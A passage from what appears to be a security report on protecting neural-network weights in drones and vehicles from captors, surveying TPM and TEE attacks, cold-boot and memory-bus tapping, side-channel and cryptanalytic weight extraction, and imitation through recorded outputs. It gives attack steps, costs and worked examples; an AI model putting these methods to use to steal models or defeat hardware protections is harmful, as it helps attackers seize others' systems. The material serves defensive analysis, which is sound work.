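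Even good firmware updates reach TPMs slowly. The Trusted Computing Group says they are rare and usually need work from both the TPM's manufacturer and the computer's manufacturer. It also warns that some TPMs may accept older firmware after an update. Someone who captures a vehicle with such a TPM might be able to bring back a flaw that the owner had fixed, provided the TPM keeps its stored secrets when its firmware changes.

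Certification gives buyers some evidence that a laboratory has tested a chip against known attacks, but The Register reports that the devices vulnerable to TPM-FAIL had FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates. STMicroelectronics cautions that no level of certification can guarantee resistance to every attack. A TPM's certificate also does not cover the wires on a drone maker's circuit board, so a certified chip can still send a disk key across them unencrypted.

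All these measures protect the key only until it reaches the main processor. Jacob and colleagues describe an older method, the cold-boot attack, in which someone abruptly restarts a computer and copies what remains in its memory. Memory chips can hold data for seconds or even minutes after the power goes off. The disk key is already in memory when the computer is restarted, so the attack works however well the TPM protected it. The remedy is for the main processor to encrypt the memory.

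### Which attacks reach the disk key

The last column of the table assumes a vehicle that unlocks its disk at start-up without a PIN.

| Attack | TPM type | Access needed | Time or cost | What the attacker obtains | Captured vehicle's disk key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening to the bus (Moxa, 2026) | Discrete | Opened, working computer | $20 and under a minute for laptops, by HP's estimate; longer for Moxa's computers | Disk key | Yes, unless a sound encrypted session protects it |
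| Impersonating the processor (TPM Genie, 2018) | Discrete | Control of the bus | Under $30 of equipment | Secrets sealed only to measurements | Yes, unless the TPM is tied to its processor |
| Voltage attack on AMD processors (*faulTPM*, 2023) | Firmware | Opened computer with a working processor | 2–3 hours, under $200 | Entire contents of the TPM | Yes, on affected AMD processors |
| TPM-FAIL (2019) | Firmware and discrete | Access to the computer, or a network connection | 4–20 minutes, or about 5 hours over a network | Signing keys | No |
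| Nuvoton side channel (CVE-2026-6923) | Discrete | Physical access and high privileges | Not published | Key-agreement key | Not directly; possibly through a recorded session |
| Opening an Infineon chip (Tarnovsky, 2010) | Discrete | The chip itself | 6–9 months to develop; microscope at $350 an hour | Stored data and keys | Yes, on that older chip |
| False certificate (CVE-2026-6726) | Any that uses the flawed code | Privileged access to the TPM | Not published | Certificate for a key outside the TPM | No |
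| RSA timing flaw (CVE-2026-6727) | Any that uses the flawed code | Privileged access to the TPM | About 2 hours on STMicroelectronics chips | Messages encrypted for the TPM | Not directly; possibly through a recorded session or key package |

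## Running the model inside protected hardware

Neither disk encryption nor a TPM protects a model once the vehicle has loaded it into working memory. Some processors can run a model in a protected area that the rest of the vehicle's software cannot read. This stops an intruder who has taken over the operating system from reading the model, but it is less effective against someone who can open the vehicle and attach equipment to its memory.

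### Reading weights from ordinary memory

Working memory usually consists of DRAM chips, which store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the computer has to renew it many times a second. Cold-boot attacks depend on the short delay between the power going off and the charge draining away, which is longer if the chip is cold.

Won and Bhasin, in *Are Cold Boot Attacks Still Feasible*, attacked a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer whose memory sits on top of the processor and is very hard to remove. They chilled the chips with a can of air duster, replaced the card holding the operating system with their own, and restarted the board. The equipment cost less than $10. At −30 °C, with only a short power cut, about 11,000 of 4.2 billion bits changed from 1 to 0. They also recovered the key to an encrypted disk. At that error rate, a copy of the racing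 drone's 13-megabyte gate detector would contain fewer than 300 wrong bits, which would probably have little effect on its behavior.

The attack worked because this Raspberry Pi neither clears its memory at start-up nor blocks an attacker's program from running. Secure boot would block the program, but a captor could then try moving the memory chips to another machine. *Ice Ice Baby* (Cui, 2023) presented a low-cost robot that does this with chips soldered to a circuit board. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot Steals RAM Data by Freezing Chips in Chilling Cybersecurity Demo*, the robot presses the frozen chips into a reader and has recovered the encrypted firmware of a Siemens industrial controller. It handles chips up to DDR3. *Cryo-Mechanical Memory Extraction Against Modern Embedded Systems* extends the method to DDR4 and DDR5 with more expensive reading equipment. The Jetson Orin uses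 a low-power relative of DDR5, so the published demonstrations do not show whether the robot would work on it.

A captor can also leave the chips in place and record the traffic on the wires between memory and processor. The processor normally fetches all the weights again for every image, so recording the traffic for a single image could capture the whole model.

A very small network can stay inside the processor, in a type of memory called SRAM. Cooling this memory does not help an attacker much. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes a test on a newer Raspberry Pi in which half the bits were wrong after a power cut of a few milliseconds at −40 °C, no better than chance. The paper also introduces an attack that needs no cooling, in which the attacker holds the voltage steady on the pin that powers the on-chip memory while the rest of the chip restarts. The researchers used it to read the memory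 of three Arm chips with 100% accuracy. One of these chips has 128 kilobytes of general-purpose on-chip memory, about three times what the Delft drone's policy needs. The attack still requires the device to start the attacker's software, and the researchers excluded devices that their makers have permanently locked.

If the processor encrypts its memory, a captor who freezes a chip or taps a wire gets only encrypted data, although the memory addresses stay visible. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers used only the addresses to work out which English words a protected dictionary program was looking up. A neural network typically reads its weights in the same order for every image, so the addresses could reveal its layer sizes but not its weights.

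### What a TEE can do that a TPM cannot

The protected area is a trusted execution environment (TEE), like the one that unlocks a Jetson's disk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three properties of a TEE: software outside it, including the core of the operating system, cannot read its memory; debugging tools do not work inside it; and the hardware can sign a statement of which program the TEE is running.

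A TPM accepts only a fixed list of commands, whereas a TEE runs programs written by its owner. A TEE can therefore decrypt and run a model without exposing the key or the weights to the operating system. A firmware TPM is itself a program that runs in a TEE.

Arm TrustZone, the usual TEE in phones, robots and drones, restricts which software can read secure memory but does not by itself encrypt the contents of the memory chips. It divides the processor's time and memory into a "normal world" and a "secure world", and the hardware blocks normal-world software from secure addresses. Cui's robot also copied the TrustZone memory of a Cisco desk phone while the phone was running. TEEs in servers usually encrypt their memory in addition to restricting access to it.

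### A model inside TrustZone on a Jetson

Developers rarely run neural networks in TrustZone, partly because its software is so limited. On a Jetson, the secure world runs a small operating system called OP-TEE, which lacks the standard C library and allows a program only one thread. Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, avoided rewriting each model by converting it to WebAssembly, a portable program format first made for web browsers. Their system works like this:

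1. Before delivery, the model's owner burns a secret into the Jetson's fuses, where only secure-world software can use it, and installs a signed program that can run WebAssembly.
2. The owner encrypts the model with a key derived from that secret, and signs it.
3. The ordinary operating system passes the encrypted file to the secure world.
4. The secure-world program checks the signature, decrypts the model and runs it there.

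The system needs no network connection, unlike an earlier one that had to contact a remote computer for its keys. The encryption also detects tampering, which prevents an attacker from flipping bits in the encrypted file and gradually learning the weights from changes in the model's outputs. An intruder with administrator rights could not copy the weights the way Naskar did, because the weights never enter the normal world.

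On a Jetson AGX Orin, the researchers timed MobileNetV2, a small network that classifies images, and PolyBench, a set of standard calculations. The table gives each time as a multiple of the time an ordinary program took outside the TEE.

| Version | MobileNetV2 | PolyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program, outside the TEE | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary program, inside the TEE | Too large to load | 1.03 |
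| WebAssembly, outside the TEE | 1.92 | 1.24 |
| WebAssembly, inside the TEE | 2.03 | 1.25 |

Vandenberghe and colleagues report that the neural network runs 6% slower in WebAssembly inside the TEE than in WebAssembly outside it. The protected network takes twice as long as an ordinary program, and WebAssembly causes almost all of the delay. The paper gives the times in microseconds, with about 400 for one image inside the TEE, but the unit should probably be milliseconds. MobileNetV2 needs some 300 million multiplications per image, far more than one processor core can do in 400 microseconds. If the unit is milliseconds, the protected network takes 0.4 seconds per image, while the Delft drone captures a new image every 11 milliseconds.

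Most of the slowdown occurs because the secure world could not use the graphics processor. That processor is the main reason to put a Jetson in a vehicle, so a designer would be reluctant to run a detector without it. The Delft policy is a better candidate for the secure world because it needs only about five million multiplications a second, which a single processor core can easily handle.

Memory is also limited. As an ordinary program, MobileNetV2 took up 14.9 megabytes, which was too much for OP-TEE to load. The racing drone's gate detector is about the same size. The WebAssembly version of MobileNetV2 ran only because it used memory from outside its own allocation, which leaves less for other protected programs.

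The study's threat model excludes side channels, fault injection and any other attack that requires opening the hardware, so it covers hacked vehicles well but barely applies to captured ones. The security of the secret in the fuses also depends on the start-up process, which a voltage glitch defeated on the older Tegra X2.

### Masked work for the graphics processor

Several research systems try to use the graphics processor without trusting it. They store scrambled weights in the processor's memory and keep the secret needed to use them in the TEE. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) analyses designs of this type, which it calls partial shielding. In one of them, the secret is the order of the weights.

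Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and 7 and receives inputs 3 and 5. The correct total is 3×2 + 5×7 = 41.

1. The owner stores the weights in the opposite order, 7 and 2.
2. The TEE adds random noise to the inputs, here 4 and 1, which makes them 7 and 6. It swaps them to match the weights, and sends 6 and 7 to the graphics processor.
3. The graphics processor calculates 6×7 + 7×2 = 56.
4. The TEE subtracts the effect of the noise, 4×2 + 1×7 = 15, and gets 41.

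Without the noise, an attacker who knew the inputs could see how the TEE had rearranged them and use that order to put the weights back in place. A real layer can have thousands of inputs, so guessing the order is infeasible.

Step 4 is difficult because calculating the effect of fresh noise takes as many multiplications as the layer itself, so the TEE still does the work it was supposed to hand over. Saini and colleagues measured the delay on a server running LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights. The first word of an answer took 187 seconds to appear with fresh noise and 3.6 seconds with noise prepared in advance.

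The faster version prepares a small number of noise patterns, such as ten, and the effect of each. For every calculation it mixes them in new random proportions:

m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α₁₀n₁₀

Here the n's are the fixed patterns and the α's are the random proportions. The mixture's effect combines the ten known effects in the same proportions, so the TEE can calculate it quickly.

The mixtures look random, but they all come from the same ten patterns. An attacker can send the TEE inputs of zero, and it will return only noise. After slightly more than ten samples, the attacker can calculate a filter that removes any mixture of the patterns. The attacker then sends a 1 in each input position in turn, with zeros everywhere else, and filters out the noise to see where the 1 has moved, which reveals the secret order.

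In simulations of the design, the attack always worked once the attacker had collected enough noise samples. Recovering the secret order for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B took 14,346 queries and about six minutes. The rebuilt model got the same score as the original on a mathematics test and ran 13 times faster than the protected version. Preparing more patterns slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

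The attack assumes that the TEE is perfectly secure but the attacker controls everything around it, as a captor would after taking over the vehicle's operating system. A drone could prepare sets of noise before launch and use each only once, but with a camera taking 90 images a second, it would need 54,000 sets for a ten-minute flight. Other attacks on partial shielding match the scrambled weights to a known public model. These attacks fail if the owner trained the model from scratch, but could work on a military detector adapted from a public model.

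### TEE.fail

Some servers have TEEs with enough encrypted memory for an entire large model. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), announced in October 2025, describes an inexpensive way to extract secrets from them. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker record the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

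The interposer recorded only encrypted data, but the encryption was deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looked the same once encrypted. The researchers used this to recover a key for digital signatures. To make a signature, software multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number, taking a few bits of the number at a time and looking up a matching value in a table. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each table entry, then watched which entries the software read and in what order. They worked out the secret number from that order after a single signature.

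On Intel servers, the researchers stole a key used to prove that a TEE is genuine. They could use it to forge this proof for any computer, and to pass NVIDIA's check for protected graphics processors while running software with no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

Owners of these servers cannot expect a software fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats such physical attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) does too, and therefore announces no plans for a mitigation. Better encryption is possible. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's older TEE for personal computers resisted these attacks by changing the encryption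 with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

### How much of TEE.fail applies to vehicles

Chuang and colleagues did not test Jetson modules or car computers, and parts of their method would be harder to use on them. Their interposer fits into a memory slot, but a Jetson's memory is soldered in place. A captor would have to remove the chips and build an adapter, which is delicate work at the speeds the memory runs. The researchers also modified the server's operating system to put the data they wanted in the part of memory they could observe. A server's owner can do that freely, but the captor of a vehicle with secure boot would have to defeat that protection first.

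The weights would also be harder to read than the key was. The researchers read the key by recognising values from a short list, but this type of memory encryption works on 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold 16 one-byte weights. A block has about 10³⁸ possible values, too many to list, so a captor would do better to look for a key that decrypts the weights.

Such a key could be vulnerable if the vehicle receives it the way Tesla's cars do. That method multiplies a point on a curve by the chip's secret number, as signing does. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key of this kind from the TEE of a blockchain service. A vehicle that did the calculation in a TEE with deterministic memory encryption might leak its secret number in the same way. Tesla does the calculation in a separate safety processor, so the experiment provides little evidence about that design.

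A stolen proof-of-identity key is useless against a drone that never contacts anyone, but like Tesla's board key, it might let a captor request new models from the owner.

### What a TEE costs a captor

A TEE can block an intruder who has no physical access, not just make the theft harder. If the Tesla that Tencent's researchers hacked had been running its networks in a TEE, they would have needed another flaw, in the TEE's own software, to get the weights.

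The extra difficulty for a captor depends on the type of TEE. If its memory is unencrypted, the captor can try to freeze the chips or tap the wires, as with an ordinary computer. If the memory is encrypted, the captor has to break the start-up process, extract a key or measure the processor while it computes. Each of these takes more skill than copying a file, and some will fail on a well-designed chip.

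The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, accepts that a TEE has limits. It aims to ensure that stealing data from one is not "an economically or logically viable attack". Whether it is viable depends on the attacker. A rival company might not spend six months extracting a delivery robot's model, but an army that faces the same drone every day might spend that long on the drone's. TEE.fail also showed that equipment that seems too expensive for most attackers can become cheap within a few years.

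None of these experiments copied a neural network's weights out of a TEE in a vehicle's computer. The evidence that a captor could do so comes from experiments on a desk phone, servers and an older NVIDIA chip, each of which covers only part of the problem. Planners can still reasonably assume that a captor could extract the weights, because Intel, AMD and Vandenberghe and colleagues all exclude the physical attacks a captor could make from the threats their systems are meant to stop.

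### A module built only for weights

A secure weight module would be designed to protect a model's weights from someone who has captured the module. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a device that stores the weights and does all the computing on them inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, only a short list of permitted operations. The owner would write the weights into a store that the rest of the device could use for inference but never read out. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the module would erase its secrets.

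The module would keep both the key and the weights in one enclosure, unlike Tesla's Hardware 4, where the key passes through a separate processor. It would also have so few functions that engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it cannot output the weights.

As of 2026, the module is still a proposal. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing protection able to resist a state's laboratories would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete module to take several years. The experts they consulted ranked the module eighth among their priorities for AI security. Some of the people who wrote the paper work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, though RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations.

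The proposal targets the largest AI models, which run in data centres and need an accelerator as powerful as a full graphics processor. A drone's networks are thousands of times smaller, so a version for drones could be much simpler. It would also have to be light, cheap enough to lose, able to survive vibration and heat, and able to distinguish a hard landing from an attempt to open it.

Even a perfectly secure module has to return outputs, which an attacker can use to train an imitation. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest returning less detailed outputs, adding noise, or watching for suspicious patterns of queries. These measures suit a chatbot better than a drone. The Delft policy's outputs are motor commands, which a captor can record 500 times a second, and adding enough noise to hide the policy would probably also make the drone fly badly.

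## Recovering a model from its emissions or its behaviour

A captor who runs a captured drone on a workbench can try to work out its model's weights from the processor's electromagnetic emissions, or from only the commands sent to the motors. Secret keys, encrypted memory and software with no usable flaw don't prevent such attempts, because the processor still multiplies inputs by weights and the motors still receive commands. Researchers have recovered weights in both ways, but only from small networks or small parts of larger ones.

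### Reading a weight from a running chip

A neuron's sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … is too long for a processor to compute in one step. The processor computes and stores w₁x₁, then adds w₂x₂ and stores the new total, and so on. Each stored number is a row of bits, and the chip's emissions vary slightly with how many of those bits are 1, or how many change when a new total replaces the old one.

An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight and check whether the guess predicts the emissions. Suppose w₁ is either 3 or 5, and the attacker tries four inputs. The table shows how many 1s the product w₁x₁ contains in binary under each guess, with invented measurements below.

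| Input x₁ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s if w₁ = 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Number of 1s if w₁ = 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Measured emission | 20 | 21 | 39 | 31 |

The emissions rise and fall with the row for 3, so w₁ is 3. The attacker can now compute the running total up to that point and find w₂ the same way. After finding every weight in a layer, the attacker can compute that layer's outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer. This method is called correlation analysis. On a real chip, noise hides the pattern, and the right guess stands out only after thousands or millions of recordings.

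Horvath and colleagues used correlation analysis in BarraCUDA, their attack on two Jetson boards. They first ran a network of the same architecture with weights they chose, to learn where to hold the probe and when each weight affects the signal. The best positions were beside small components near the chip. On the older board, each weight had about 35,000 possible values, and some weights took up to 20 million recordings to identify.

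After days of recording and preparation, each weight took the researchers five or six minutes to extract. At five minutes each, a detector with three million weights would take

3,000,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 28 years

on one computer, or about ten days on a thousand. The Delft drone's policy, with 10,180 weights, would take five weeks on one computer.

These estimates assume that every weight is as easy to recover as the ones in the experiment. Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 weights and biases from the first two layers of a network on the older board, and 316 weights from the first layer of a network on the newer board. They also filled both networks with random numbers instead of trained weights.

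The newer board was harder to attack because its chip usually processes four 8-bit weights at once. An attacker then has to guess all four together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Setting three of the four inputs to zero isolates one weight, which has only 256 possible values. The researchers made this work on a one-layer network whose inputs they controlled directly, but did not establish whether it works in deeper layers. They judged a full extraction beyond their own computing resources but not "beyond a well-founded commercial or state attacker".

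### Why deeper layers are harder

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, published in November 2026, found that the number of recordings an attacker needs rises steeply for deeper layers. Horvath and colleagues had expected deeper layers to need no more recordings than the first ones, and three of those five researchers later worked on the 2026 paper. It used simulated emissions with all noise removed, so the attacker sees exactly how many bits change at each step.

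The table shows how many of these perfect recordings the attacker needed to make a copy as accurate as the original. For comparison, the team also attacked AES, a standard cipher, and recovered its full key.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | n/a | n/a (16-byte key) | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, an image classifier | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
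| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

Part of the difficulty comes from rounding. The simulated networks used 16-bit numbers, which have gaps between them. Between 8 and 16, the gap is about 0.008, so a processor that adds either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gets 8 both times. If two possible weights lead to the same stored total, an attacker cannot tell them apart from the emissions. Ciphers don't have this problem because their designers make sure that a small change in the key changes the result completely.

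Deeper layers also give the attacker less varied data. A classifier gradually discards the differences between pictures of trucks, so different pictures produce the same numbers in its later layers. In VGG-11, 500 recordings were enough for an approximate copy of the second layer, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Real photographs, which a captor can easily supply, worked better than the random inputs used in earlier studies.

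The attack on ResNet-18 failed in the second-to-last layer after about 2,400 hours of graphics processor time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. An army could spend many times that, but if the number of recordings needed keeps growing exponentially with depth, a larger budget would recover only a few more layers.

Noise is a more serious obstacle. When the team added random noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits, the eight-layer classifier needed about 200,000 recordings instead of 5,000. At 16 bits, even 800,000 were not enough. The team estimated the noise in the BarraCUDA experiment at 850 bits. With that much noise, 12.24 million recordings of a trained network gave the exact values of only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.74% in the second.

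The same simulation gave 86% and 76% under BarraCUDA's more favourable conditions, in which the weights are random and the attacker always knows the true values of the earlier weights. A real captor has to guess the earlier weights, and some of those guesses are wrong.

The estimate of ten days on a thousand computers is therefore much too low for a deep detector. The Delft policy has only four sets of weights to recover, so depth would be less of a problem there, but noise would still be one. The researchers doubt that better measuring equipment and more recordings will be enough without new methods. They did not test networks that use whole numbers, which they think may be easier to attack. This matters for vehicles because designers often convert weights to 8-bit whole numbers to make inference faster.

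### Approximate and partial copies

A captor rarely needs every weight to be exact. For the eight-layer classifier, 5,000 noise-free recordings gave a copy that matched the original's accuracy of 84%, though even 150,000 did not give a perfect copy. Many wrong weights were so close to the right ones that rounding removed the difference. Other errors disappeared where the network turns negative numbers into zero.

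The main use of white-box access against drones that are still flying is to design altered images that fool their models. Images designed on the approximate copy fooled the original about as often as images designed with the true weights, and more often than images designed on a separate classifier that the team had trained for the same task.

Even a partial extraction can help an attacker. The attacker can tell where recovery starts to fail, because the best guess no longer fits the recordings much better than the others. The team kept the layers it had recovered before that point and trained the rest from scratch. The more layers it had recovered, the fewer labelled pictures it needed to match the original's accuracy, and the more often its altered images worked. These results all come from noise-free simulations, so even an approximate copy would take far more recordings on a real chip.

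Horvath and colleagues suggest making the emissions harder to use by performing the multiplications in a random order, or by mixing random numbers into the calculation so that the stored totals no longer depend directly on the weights. The random numbers slow the network down, which is a problem for a vehicle that has to react within milliseconds. The team also suggests shielding, but a captor can remove it. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which does not help once someone has captured the device.

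### Recovering the architecture

Both studies assume the attacker already knows the architecture. That is reasonable if the owner adapted a public model, because the captor can try the well-known designs. For an unfamiliar network, the captor must first work out the number, type and size of the layers.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of side-channel attacks, lists architecture, weights and inputs as attackers' three main targets. Someone who captures a working vehicle already controls the inputs. Architecture is much easier to recover than weights, because a layer takes longer to run and leaves a larger trace than a single multiplication.

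In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the architectures of neural networks running on the Google Edge TPU, a chip for small devices. They recorded the chip's emissions while it ran the target network. They then ran possible first layers of different types and sizes on the chip, and kept the one whose emissions best matched the start of the recording. They repeated this for each later layer in turn, so they didn't have to test every possible combination of layers.

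The method identified layer settings with 99.91% accuracy, including in large public networks such as ResNet-50. It does not need the network's outputs or knowledge of the chip's internal design. However, the attacker must load other models onto the device and set the target model's weights to zero. Secure boot and encryption would normally prevent both on a captured vehicle. A captor could make the comparison recordings on another chip of the same type, but small differences between chips might make the match less reliable.

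TPUXtract recovers a model's architecture but none of its weights. A captor who knows only the architecture can build an untrained network of the same shape, which is no use for flying a drone. But the attack in BarraCUDA requires the attacker to know the architecture already, and the captor now does. The captor can also look for public models of the same design.

### Solving for the weights from the outputs

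An attacker can sometimes calculate a model's weights from its inputs and outputs, without measuring the chip. Many networks pass each neuron's total through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As an input gradually changes, the output of such a network follows a straight line that bends wherever a neuron switches on or off, and the attacker can work out the weights from these bends.

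Take a network with one neuron and two inputs:

y = 5 × ReLU(2x₁ + 6x₂ − 4)

An attacker who sees only x₁, x₂ and y could proceed as follows:

1. Keep x₂ at 0 and slowly raise x₁. The output stays at 0 until x₁ reaches 2, then starts to rise. The neuron has switched on.
2. Just past this bend, raise each input slightly. The output rises 10 times as much as x₁ and 30 times as much as x₂, so the second weight is three times the first.
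3. Call the weights 1 and 3. The neuron's total must be zero at the bend, where x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 0, so the bias is −2.
4. Choose the multiplier that gives the right slope, which is 10.

The result is y = 10 × ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2). The numbers differ from the original, but the output is the same for every input.

A larger network has many bends. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker measures the change in slope at each bend, groups the bends that belong to the same neuron, and works out which side of its bends each neuron is active on. After solving the first layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and repeat the process on the next layer.

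Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, developed this approach for networks with several layers by borrowing methods for breaking ciphers. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) gives the size of the networks they extracted and the number of queries (inputs the attacker submits to see the output).

Two recent attacks go further. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recovers small image networks of unknown architecture. A neuron in such a network takes input from only a small patch of the picture, so most of its recovered weights are zero. The size of the non-zero patch and the distance from one patch to the next show how the layer is built. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong,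 2026) recovers one block of a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

The table's last column shows how long the queries would take on a device that answers 500 a second, the rate at which the Delft policy runs. It doesn't include the time for the attacker's own calculations.

| Attack | Network | Queries | Time at 500 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | One hidden layer, 100,480 weights | 3 million | 1 hour 40 minutes |
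| Carlini and colleagues | Three layers, 1,110 weights | 230,000 | 8 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | Two convolutional layers | 1.5 million | 49 minutes |
| Zheng and colleagues | One Transformer block, 1.05 million weights | Under 500,000 | Under 17 minutes |

### Why these calculations are hard to apply to a vehicle

The attacks in the table need direct access to the network. The captor of a locked drone can supply camera images and read motor commands, but other software sits between these signals and the networks. On the Delft drone, the captor cannot set the policy's inputs directly, and the motor commands would combine bends from the policy, the gate detector, and the program that estimates position and speed.

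The 2020 attack also needs a network that calculates with high precision, usually in 64-bit numbers, because it relies on tiny changes in the output. Vehicles normally use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* rules out attacks of this type on its own 16-bit image networks because of their lower precision, larger size and different structure.

Zheng and colleagues have since weakened the precision limit. Their attack also worked on blocks that calculate with 16-bit numbers, and the copies' outputs differed from the originals' by less than 1%. But they built the blocks for the experiment, could feed in any numbers within a size limit, and saw all 256 numbers that the largest block produced. A complete Transformer stacks many blocks, and a captor would see only the last block's output.

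Coarse outputs make the attack harder but don't reliably prevent it. Carlini and colleagues suggested adding noise or returning only a label, such as "truck", and acknowledged that either would easily break their attack. Wu and colleagues cite later attacks that get around some of these measures, including one that overcomes rounded outputs by comparing inputs that are further apart and others that need only labels.

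Attacks that use only labels have difficulty with neurons that are almost always active. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) point out that catching such a neuron switching off becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers. Ignoring even one leaves an error in the copy. They propose recovering its weights indirectly, from the layers that follow, which takes fewer queries.

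A captor can also combine queries with measurements. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* mentions 2026 work by Coqueret and colleagues that uses electromagnetic emissions only to detect whether a neuron is active, and calculates the weights from there. The attacker then only needs to read a yes-or-no answer from the noisy signal instead of a 16-bit number. This could suit a captor better than either method alone, because the captor has both the device and its outputs.

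### Training neurons to be alike

In 2025, Ashley Kurian (*TPUXtract*'s first author) and Aydin Aysu proposed the first defence designed specifically against these cryptanalytic attacks. It makes the neurons in a layer similar. The attacks work best when neurons differ clearly, according to *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, an announcement from their university, NC State.

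During training, the defence adds a penalty for differences between neurons to the usual penalty for errors:

total penalty = errors + λ × (sum of squared differences between the weights of paired neurons)

A larger λ makes the neurons more alike. Similar neurons were expected to switch on at nearly the same input, so that the attacker would measure a mixture of their weights at each bend. Accuracy changed by less than 1%, and the protected network runs as fast as an ordinary one. The researchers extracted the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to four hours, but failed to extract the protected ones in attacks lasting days.

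Wu and colleagues broke the defence a year later. They found that similar neurons almost never switched together when the attacker changed the input by a small enough amount, so the attacker could still measure each neuron separately. With the smallest changes they tried, no similar neurons switched together in any of six protected networks.

The original attack had failed at a later step, when it grouped the bends by neuron. For neurons with 784 weights, it attributed two measurements to the same neuron if just ten weights agreed. Similar neurons easily passed this test, so the attack merged them. Wu and colleagues compared all the measured weights and the biases. This raised the share of first-layer neurons recovered from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with errors of at most about one part in five million.

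Wu and colleagues tested only the first layer, where Kurian and Aysu recommend applying the defence, of small networks that read handwritten digits. The defence may still delay a captor who uses older software. But the captor can keep the recorded answers and analyse them again when someone publishes a better method, and the owner cannot retrain the drone's network after losing the drone.

### Imitating what the vehicle does

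A captor can also train an imitation on the vehicle's recorded responses, without recovering the weights. The imitation can have a different architecture, so the captor doesn't need to know the original's. The method works with any activation function, however coarsely the vehicle rounds its outputs.

A control policy is a good target for imitation because it outputs commands so often. The Delft policy would produce 1.8 million examples in an hour. If the captor cannot see the policy's inputs, the imitating model has to learn the whole mapping from camera images to motor commands, which takes a larger network and more varied examples.

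A good match on recorded flights does not guarantee that the imitation can fly. A small error takes it off course, into a situation that the recordings may not include, where it is likely to make a larger error. Engineers who train one controller to copy another deal with this by flying the imitation in a simulator, recording what the original controller would do in each new situation, and retraining the imitation with those outputs. A captor with a working vehicle can do the same, although the vehicle produces outputs only at its normal speed.

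Detectors are harder to imitate. A drone's detector may produce a labelled box around every truck it finds, but the captor sees only whether the drone turns towards one. That is much less information per image, and a drone that does not turn towards a truck may have failed to detect it or selected another target. The captor could still learn which vehicles the drone attacks and from what distance, without learning exactly how the detector recognises them.

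An imitation is also less useful than the real weights for designing camouflage. But the captor can test designs on the captured drone by putting pictures of a truck with different paint schemes and netting in front of its camera, and keeping the designs that the drone does not respond to.

A company that offers a model over the internet can limit each customer's queries, but it is hard to cut off a captor once the drone has no radio link. Limiting restarts helps little, because the captor can run the drone for days on an external power supply and collect millions of answers from a single start. Even if the weights stayed secret, the captor could still study the drone's behaviour, because its motors need unencrypted commands.

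## Why homomorphic encryption is considered too slow for battlefield inference

Disk encryption, TPMs and TEEs all leave the weights unencrypted somewhere in the vehicle while the model runs. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) would avoid this by letting a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A captor who copied the memory or measured the processor would find only encrypted weights. But FHE is extremely slow. One system published in November 2026 needs almost ten seconds to classify a tiny image on a data-centre chip, while a typical video camera captures a new image every 33 milliseconds. Faster hardware would not solve the problem of where to keep the key that decrypts the result.

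### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

The Stack calls fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) the "holy grail" of cryptography and notes that thirty years passed before Craig Gentry showed it was possible. He published the first working design in 2009.

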